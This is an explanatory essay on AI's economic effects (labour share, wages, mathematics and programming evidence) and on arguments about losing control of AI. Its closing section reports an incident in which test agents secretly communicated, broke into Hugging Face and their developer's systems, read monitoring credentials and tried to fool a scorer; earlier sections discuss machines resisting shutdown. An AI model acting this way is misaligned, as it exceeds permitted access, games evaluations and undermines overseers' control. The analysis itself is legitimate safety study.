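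Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output. The best way to divide the pool is then the same whatever its size, so output, Y, is proportional to the pool:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here A is the output from one extra unit of compute. Before full automation, more computers could make each worker more valuable, because production needed both. After full automation, their contributions add together. Compute (Q) can keep growing while the workers' contribution (H) stays fixed for a given population, so in the long run output grows as fast as compute. Any supplementary work left to people adds another term to the equation, but that work is always worth less than the output of the compute that could replace those workers.

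In a competitive market, a worker earns what they add to output, which is A × α. Suppose the compute needed to replace an accountant rents for $30 an hour. No employer will pay the accountant more than that, but competition between employers will push the wage up to about $30, since each hour of the accountant's work saves $30 of compute. If the economy then grows a hundredfold by adding data centres, the accountant still earns $30 an hour and almost all the new income goes to the data centres' owners. Supplementary work pays less than its replacement cost, because otherwise employers would automate it.

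David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. By this principle of comparative advantage, people could specialise in some work and leave the rest to machines. People would still have something useful to do, but the principle doesn't guarantee them good pay. If people alone did part of the bottleneck work, that part would hold back everything else, and comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise. As Restrepo points out, a large enough country produces both goods, and its costs set the price at which its small partner can sell. Machines correspond to the large country, so the cost of compute sets the wage.

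Wages could still rise if AI also improved technology. In an extension of the model, machines do scientific work, and each unit of compute produces more as knowledge grows. Restrepo's equations imply that wages would then rise at the same rate as technology. The labour share would still tend to zero, because owners of compute would gain both from better technology and from having more compute. Growth here is fast but never explosive, largely because α stops falling and compute grows at a fixed rate. Those assumptions leave out the feedback by which better software enlarges the automated workforce.

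### An illustration of the falling labour share

In the model, the labour share can't exceed H/(Q + H), the human share of all the compute in the economy. The following example illustrates how that ceiling behaves and is not a forecast.

If each of 8 billion people counts as 10^16 operations a second, the low end of the range Restrepo cites for a human brain, H is 8 × 10^25. If Q starts at 10^21, his figure for the world's current peak capacity, and grows 2.5-fold a year, it must grow 80,000-fold to equal H and bring the ceiling to 50%. That takes ln 80,000 / ln 2.5 ≈ 12.3 years. The 2.5-fold rate is how fast the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026.

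| Ceiling on the labour share | Years, at 10^16 per person | Years, at 10^18 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| 10% | 14.7 | 19.7 |
| 1% | 17.3 | 22.4 |

Making each person a hundred times harder to replace delays every date by only about five years. (Lichtenberg's article gives 10^18 as the power of all human brains combined, which is too low by a factor of eight billion.)

The starting point may be too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. At the H100's rated speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^22 operations a second, which would bring every date nearly four years closer. Replacing a person may also take fewer than 10^16 operations a second. Even if OpenAI had all the AI chips in the world, each of its automated researchers would have only 1.5 × 10^15 operations a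 second, using Chan and colleagues' rough figure of 20 million researchers.

The growth rate matters much more. If compute doubled every two years, the ceiling would take about 33 years to fall to 50% and 46 years to fall to 1%. Epoch AI reports that growth in new capacity has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023, with weak signs of further slowing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give reasons to expect more slowing in *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo's chapter. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, and chip features are now approaching the size of atoms. Without better chips or algorithms, twice the computing power costs twice as much.

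The example also becomes implausible if taken too far. Once compute produces half of all output, another year of 2.5-fold growth in compute would raise output by 75%. Companies can expand compute this quickly today partly because a much larger economy pays for it. Thompson and colleagues therefore want models that explain how the economy pays for compute, rather than assuming that compute grows. If compute stopped at ten times the human total, the ceiling would settle at about 9%.

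They also argue that automation could be slow even after it becomes possible. One study they cite estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. In 2025 they also cited a best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, to show that some abilities might need vastly more compute. But by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

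### Wages along the way

A long-run model can't show how people who depend on wages fare during the transition. Korinek and Suh (2024) model the transition itself in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by how hard they are to automate and let machines take over harder and harder ones. In their model, automation at first raises wages, because the economy becomes more productive and still needs people for the remaining tasks. Later it lowers wages, as displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left.

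Labour stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, which puts the threshold at 82% of tasks. Saving and investment raise this threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the growth of capital.

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
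|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Takes off earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Grows as capital builds up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

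The collapse in wages stops when a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. Under Korinek and Suh's formula and starting values, this floor is about 36% of the initial wage. Wages can also fall with little warning. In another example, with ten times as much capital as labour, they rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

This seems to contradict Restrepo, who argues that workers as a group can't lose. He reasons that some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they could earn more there, an efficient economy would already have moved them, so their wages outside must be at least as high. But his proof starts from an economy with no compute, and Thompson and colleagues object that workers might still lose in going from today's partial automation to full automation. Korinek and Suh's model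 shows how both claims can be true. In the model, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation, but wages are higher in between, where workers are now.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the decline in the US labour share accounted for 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. It also concludes that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries studied. These findings fit the early part of Korinek and Suh's curve, where wages rise, but offer little reassurance about the end of it.

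Averages also hide large differences between workers. Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if a shortage of compute holds automation back, since employers automate each task only when they can afford to. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay, while people whose work still can't be automated earn a temporary premium. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers whom AI can't directly replace into two groups, according to whether the AI industry needs their labour. Lichtenberg suggests electricians on data-centre sites as a current example of workers the industry needs.

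Scarce materials could make workers worse off. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. Even with business-as-usual automation, wages then peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Restrepo concedes that his argument about an AI-free zone fails under such scarcity, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and materials, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Korinek and Suh find that automated research could raise wages again after a collapse, but they don't model it together with the fixed resource.

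### Work that people want from people

Some customers pay for human work because a human does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are much of what spectators pay to see. Restrepo anticipates this objection and argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless system that knew them perfectly, or would deny sick children a better diagnosis. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less so for sport.

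Thompson and colleagues don't think this seriously weakens the model's account of growth, since the economy could expand without more athletes. But it could matter a great deal for the labour share. Suppose people spent a tenth of their income on things that only other people could provide, however rich they became. At least a tenth of national income would then go to the providers, so the labour share would never approach zero. Rising incomes have shifted spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment, though machines could do much of the work in all three.

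Societies might also reserve some jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of them, wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything. Support for reserving these jobs could weaken, however, if AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones. A large labour share would also not guarantee everyone a living, because sport and entertainment tend to pay a few stars extremely well.

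### Who owns the compute

If most income goes to the owners of compute, a household's prospects depend on how much compute it owns. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many ordinary savers own shares in these companies, but Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, has warned that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets, according to Lichtenberg.

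Ownership could become more unequal. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), saving comes increasingly from the income of capital and artificial labour as automation advances. People who already own machines can use that income to buy more, while people who live on wages have less to invest. Korinek and Suh expect unusually high returns on compute to fade as companies build more of it. That would limit the profit on each chip, but owners as a group could still receive nearly all income.

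Fink proposes helping more people invest, for instance through retirement accounts. BlackRock would benefit from that, which doesn't make it a bad idea. The problem is that people would need to buy their stake while they still earned wages.

### Ways to share the income

A universal income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would not depend on earlier savings. It could be affordable if output soared. With output per person at ten times today's level, a tax of 10% of national income could pay everyone today's average income. However, the tax would have to fall mainly on capital, and in Korinek and Suh's model the accumulation of capital holds wages up during the transition. Taxing capital heavily too early could therefore hurt the workers the payment was supposed to help.

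Money also wouldn't replace everything people get from a job. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, warn that a universal income could leave a "meaning vacuum". They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs estimated in 2013 to be easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying, but this pattern had weakened or even reversed in estimates from 2023. They would rather use the gains from AI to guarantee everyone a job in fields such as education, mental health support and environmental restoration. But they accept that people who keep working may feel useless if machines can do everything better, and a guaranteed job might not solve that.

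A further objection is that sharing income does not change who has ownership and the power that comes with it. Restrepo mentions the option of treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. The public would then have a claim on the compute itself instead of relying on taxing its owners. The comparison with land is weak in one respect, because chips wear out within years and somebody has to keep paying for new ones. If the public took all the returns, private investors would stop building data centres, and the government would have to decide how many to build and where. It would also gain control of the economy's most important resource.

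Governments could instead slow automation to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a planner who wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start holding automation back in about year 14, and wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. Workers could do better if the government allowed full automation and gave them part of the extra output. The case for slowing automation to protect wages is strongest for people who doubt that any government would share the output this way.

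O'Neill and colleagues think such measures are not enough on their own, because the main danger may be capitalism rather than AI. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that rich people will use AI to replace workers, which he blames on "the capitalist system". They favour a "post-growth" economy, which would aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits instead of pursuing ever-higher GDP. Under their proposals, AI companies would become collectively owned non-profits, or governments would nationalise AI development or run it jointly through an international laboratory modelled on CERN.

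Restrepo's model partly supports O'Neill and colleagues on income. Total output rises in the model, so any widespread poverty would come from the rules about who owns the machines. Their argument about safety is less convincing. They claim that building AGI in an economy devoted to growth would amount to training it to pursue growth, but a company's desire for profit doesn't automatically become its model's goal. It is more plausible that competition pushes companies to take risks, though rival governments could race each other too. O'Neill and colleagues don't test their proposals in an economic model, and only suggest existing models that could be adapted.

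An old objection to replacing markets is that no central planner could do all the necessary calculations. O'Neill and colleagues answer that AGI might remove this limit. But faster calculation would not tell planners what people want or give them reasons to act on it.

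## What has happened in fields where machines already match experts

As of autumn 2026, mathematics is the field where machines have come closest to matching the best human experts. Programming is not far behind, and researchers have measured the effects on output more carefully there. In both fields, machines became very fast at part of the work while people kept doing the rest.

### Famous problems in mathematics

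In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered a million dollars for each solution. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, as Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* In early September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years.

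The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on AI and young mathematicians. A month earlier, Fields Medalist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Members of the Lean community independently confirmed that the hypothesis is true, but by late November nobody had worked out the ideas behind the proof, so mathematicians can't yet explain why it is true.

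Many of them had already objected to this kind of result. On 11 September Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem reliably meant that someone had had a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the idea, sometimes for decades, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce answers too fast for anyone to do this, and without crediting the earlier work behind those answers.

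Henry Cohn gives a more practical reason to care about understanding. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he argues that people who don't understand a subject can't simply ask for the answers they need, because they don't know what to ask. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for shortcuts that cause extra work later.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, though Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections "will not age well". He argues that groups of mathematicians could share the work of interpreting AI proofs, as they do with the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages that no single person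 can fully absorb. András Juhász of Oxford University admits he fears for his own job. But in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he argues that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand mathematics, and shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

These writers all value understanding, but they disagree about whether it will follow if the answers come before it. The largest AI proofs are too recent to settle the question. Someone would also have to want to explain those proofs, and the profession has mostly rewarded people for being the first to prove a result.

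### Careers and credit

Young mathematicians are the most exposed, because few have permanent posts. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

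More than half of those who used AI in their research said they didn't like using it. Even so, more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and before the Riemann proof that followed. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reads the answers as a picture of "a dying field". That conclusion is premature, since the survey recorded expectations and nobody has yet counted how many people left.

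Universities will also have to change how they evaluate job candidates. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that current models can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, so departments can no longer learn much about a candidate from a list of publications. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules for similar reasons. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, which the conference makes public with their names, and must add a video of one author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Submissions rose despite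 the rules, with 1,665 on the conference's public list in November, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions.

Mathematicians also disagree about who should get the credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

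Who is named as an author matters because credit helps decide who gets jobs and because authors are expected to answer for their mistakes. OpenAI can answer for a mistake, but putting only its name on a paper hides the people who did the work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes paper names OpenAI as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and models produced it together. Naming Claude as an author is more open about the machine's part, but a model can't lose a job or reputation over an error.

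Mathematics is unusual in two ways that limit what it can show about other fields. A computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics much easier to automate than law or management. Universities also pay mathematicians partly to teach, so machines could take over proving theorems long before this had a visible effect on salaries.

### Twice as many code changes

The best evidence from programming comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

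Average monthly output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Setting the goal did little by itself. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and further as they used it more. Light users gained nothing, while the heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months, though they may have used AI heavily because they were already productive.

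To measure how much of this increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The comparison misses anything that helped everyone at once, such as automated review, so AI's full effect could be a multiple anywhere from 1.5 to 2.09.

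The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. But the company was close to an ideal setting, with no limits on spending for AI tools and a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in programs started since 2022. In older programs, output rose by 12%, which could be due to chance.

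The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by having AI review more of them. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

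The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. This measure is rough because it misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Counting pull requests also doesn't show whether customers got anything they wanted.

### Why software releases rose much less

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

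Slow stages can produce such a gap, just as they can hold back automated AI research. Computer scientists call the general formula Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work on each release and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. Output is then multiplied by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

An increase of 180% makes k equal to 2.8, and 30% more releases means output of 1.3. Solving for s gives

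s = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/2.8) ≈ 0.36

The figures are consistent with coding having been about 36% of the work, with the rest spent on deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and so on. In that case, even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%.

The 36% is an illustration, not a measurement. It relies on the 180% increase, which is the top of a range, and if k were 2 the share would be 46%. The calculation also treats more coding activity as faster coding. But if activity rose to 2.8 times its earlier level and releases to 1.3 times theirs, developers did more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra coding may have gone into bigger releases and some into projects that never shipped.

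Economists call stages like these "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes an example from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. They ask what would happen if machines did some of today's work with infinite productivity. Their answer is that GDP would be multiplied by

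(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that now pays for the automated work. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of software can replace a missing electrician. At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1/(1 − s), the same limit that Amdahl's law gives for infinitely fast coding.

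| Work done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, and at that value they put the gain from automating cognitive work at 18%. Even on their assumptions, this is probably too low as a forecast, because the calculation keeps the amount of all other work fixed. If former office workers moved into building, nursing or teaching, output would rise further. The result also depends heavily on σ. In the table, the gain from automating cognitive work is more than twelve times larger at 0.75 than at 0.3.

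### Jobs, pay and productivity in the United States

If slow stages hold back the gains from AI, its effects on the whole economy should still be small, and most American figures for late 2026 fit that. Output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of growth rates over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). A jump in productivity from AI would show up in this figure first, though the figure would miss benefits that people don't pay for.

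Few businesses may yet use AI enough for it to have much effect. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. A business that uses AI only to write an occasional email counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

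U.S. unemployment was 4.0% in November, as HRD America reports in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). This low rate rules out mass unemployment so far, but hiring had stalled. The unemployment rate can also hide trouble for people entering a profession, since many settle for a different job or stay in education.

In the same Fortune article, Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The true number could be lower, since companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or higher, since the count leaves out jobs that employers never advertised because AI did the work. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend. Those jobs come from building AI rather than using it, and may not last once construction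 slows.

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This is the figure that looks most like the long-run prediction of a vanishing labour share, but it doesn't measure how much AI contributed, and labour's share of US income was declining long before language models existed. Gross domestic income also includes the cost of equipment wearing out, so companies that buy many short-lived chips can push employees' share down without anyone's pay falling.

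### A measured benefit in medicine

A Swedish trial of breast screening measured a public benefit of AI more directly than most studies of AI have. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists. In the full results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Because the women were assigned at random, AI is by far the most likely explanation for the difference.

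Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The result matters because finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. Reading images is one stage of cancer care, so the women whose cancers the system found still needed biopsies, surgeons and hospital beds. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it can't show how well AI would do alone.

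### When no weak link is left

Machines that matched people at everything could also review the code, test it and explain the proofs. The stages that now slow down programmers and mathematicians would speed up too, so experience with partial automation could badly understate the effects of full automation.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate this. In one scenario, machines across the economy keep improving at the pace of the past seventy years. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% above its earlier trend. In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Projected income then becomes infinite before 2060 and the equations break down, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

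They run each scenario in several versions, including one in which machines eventually do every task and one in which people always keep about 3% of them. In the long run, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep some tasks it eventually falls to about the rate at which people themselves improve. Yet in the slower scenario, the versions are almost indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Modest growth today is therefore compatible with either future, so economists can't use it to predict what full automation would bring.

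The choice between the two scenarios rests on weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, a step they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each group takes weak links. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) takes them less seriously, arguing that even if laws or customers' preferences kept large parts of the economy from being automated, output could still grow enormously before those parts held it back. It gives explosive growth this century about an even chance if automation is nearly complete. By Jones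 and Tonetti's formula, again with σ at 0.3, infinite productivity at 95% of tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6. That increase would be huge within a decade but unremarkable over a century.

Weak links offer much less protection against harm, because an attacker may only need to break one stage of a process that needs every stage to work. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had automated enough of the economy to make most people much richer.

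## How people could lose control of the machines

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The usual argument that human-level machines could bring this about has four premises:

1. Machines may become better than people at achieving goals.
2. Their goals may differ from ours, because nobody can specify or train goals exactly.
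3. Most goals give a capable machine a reason to resist being stopped and to gain resources.
4. Attempts to correct the machines may then fail.

A "goal" here is whatever outcome a system's behaviour tends to bring about, so the argument doesn't require machines to be conscious. All four premises must be true for the argument to work. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. Someone who gives each 50% should put it at about 6%. Modest disagreements about the premises can therefore produce very different views of the danger.

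### The premises and their weak points

The idea that machines could take over is about as old as computer science. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could become smarter by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His argument assumes that progress will not stop well short of human ability. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied in 2019 that although chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, they survive only because people allow it.

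In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener explained how a machine could do exactly what people asked and still ruin them. He imagined a machine that learns to win a war game. If the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Russell finds the same fault in what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue.

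Companies train a language model to imitate human text and then reward the answers and actions that score well, without anyone writing down its goals. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to other researchers, argued that this makes matters worse, because a system that imitates people may pick up human goals and pursue them for itself. The premise about goals fails if training gives models goals close enough to what people intend. Language models do carry out most ordinary requests much as people mean them, which counts against the premise, though such requests rarely test a model's goals.

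Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) added that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims. A machine will do better at curing a disease or making paper clips if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and has more money and computers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined this with the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine would not drop a harmful goal just because it became cleverer. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

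The word "most" is the weak point of this premise. An assistant that has to book one flight by noon gains almost nothing from taking over a data centre, and would probably fail if it tried. The premise applies best to machines that have open-ended goals and a good chance of taking over such resources without being stopped.

Russell thinks engineers could also remove the reason to resist, by building machines that are uncertain about what people want. To see why this might work, suppose a machine has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets the owner decide, and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the average is

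½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

so the machine does best to leave the off switch alone. The advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain that its plan is good, and deferring becomes a cost if the owner sometimes stops good plans by mistake. Russell said in 2024 that such machines were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

The last safeguard is people's ability to correct a machine or turn it off. Turing mentioned turning off the power, without much faith in it, and Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. His argument is convincing for a superintelligence but much less so for a machine only as capable as a person, since organisations routinely control employees who are cleverer than their managers. Chan and colleagues describe a more gradual failure. As AI systems take over AI research, people could lose the opportunity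 to spot problems and the expertise to fix them, and misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

### Three objections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make one of the fullest cases against this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in charge throughout. They argue that safety depends less on a system's intelligence than on how much power it has, and that people decide how much power to hand over. Companies can restrict a system's access, monitor it and install fail-safes, and they have commercial reasons to do so. A machine that took its instructions as literally as Wiener's would show its faults in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

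Because intelligence and power are different things, safety need not depend on giving every system perfect goals. But this holds only if systems have no more power than people give them, and a system that is good at hacking can take more. Good behaviour in minor jobs is also weak evidence of how a system will behave in important ones if it can tell the two apart.

Others deny that intelligence brings any wish for power. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear AI are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto it, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, says machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds it in. Russell answers that no instinct is necessary, since a machine that is switched off can't achieve its objective. A machine that plans far enough ahead would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off. Experiments are needed to show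 whether the systems that companies train actually behave this way.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell accepts that it might understand them perfectly well, but understanding them would give it no reason to stop if avoiding them weren't part of its goal.

The most practical objection is that engineers will fix faults as they appear. Pinker trusts the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to do this. Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures in advance, and that the existing one did not prevent Chernobyl. The objection has considerable historical support, since aircraft and medicines did become safer through repeated correction. But repeated correction requires early failures to be visible and small enough to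 survive. Engineers also need time to respond before the next system arrives, and faster AI research would shorten that time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI reduced the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and told it to use only the specified flaw. But about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model,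 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them.

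The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Within hours they had worked out how to get the correct answers, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they got them. They then spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have got full marks just by submitting the answers.

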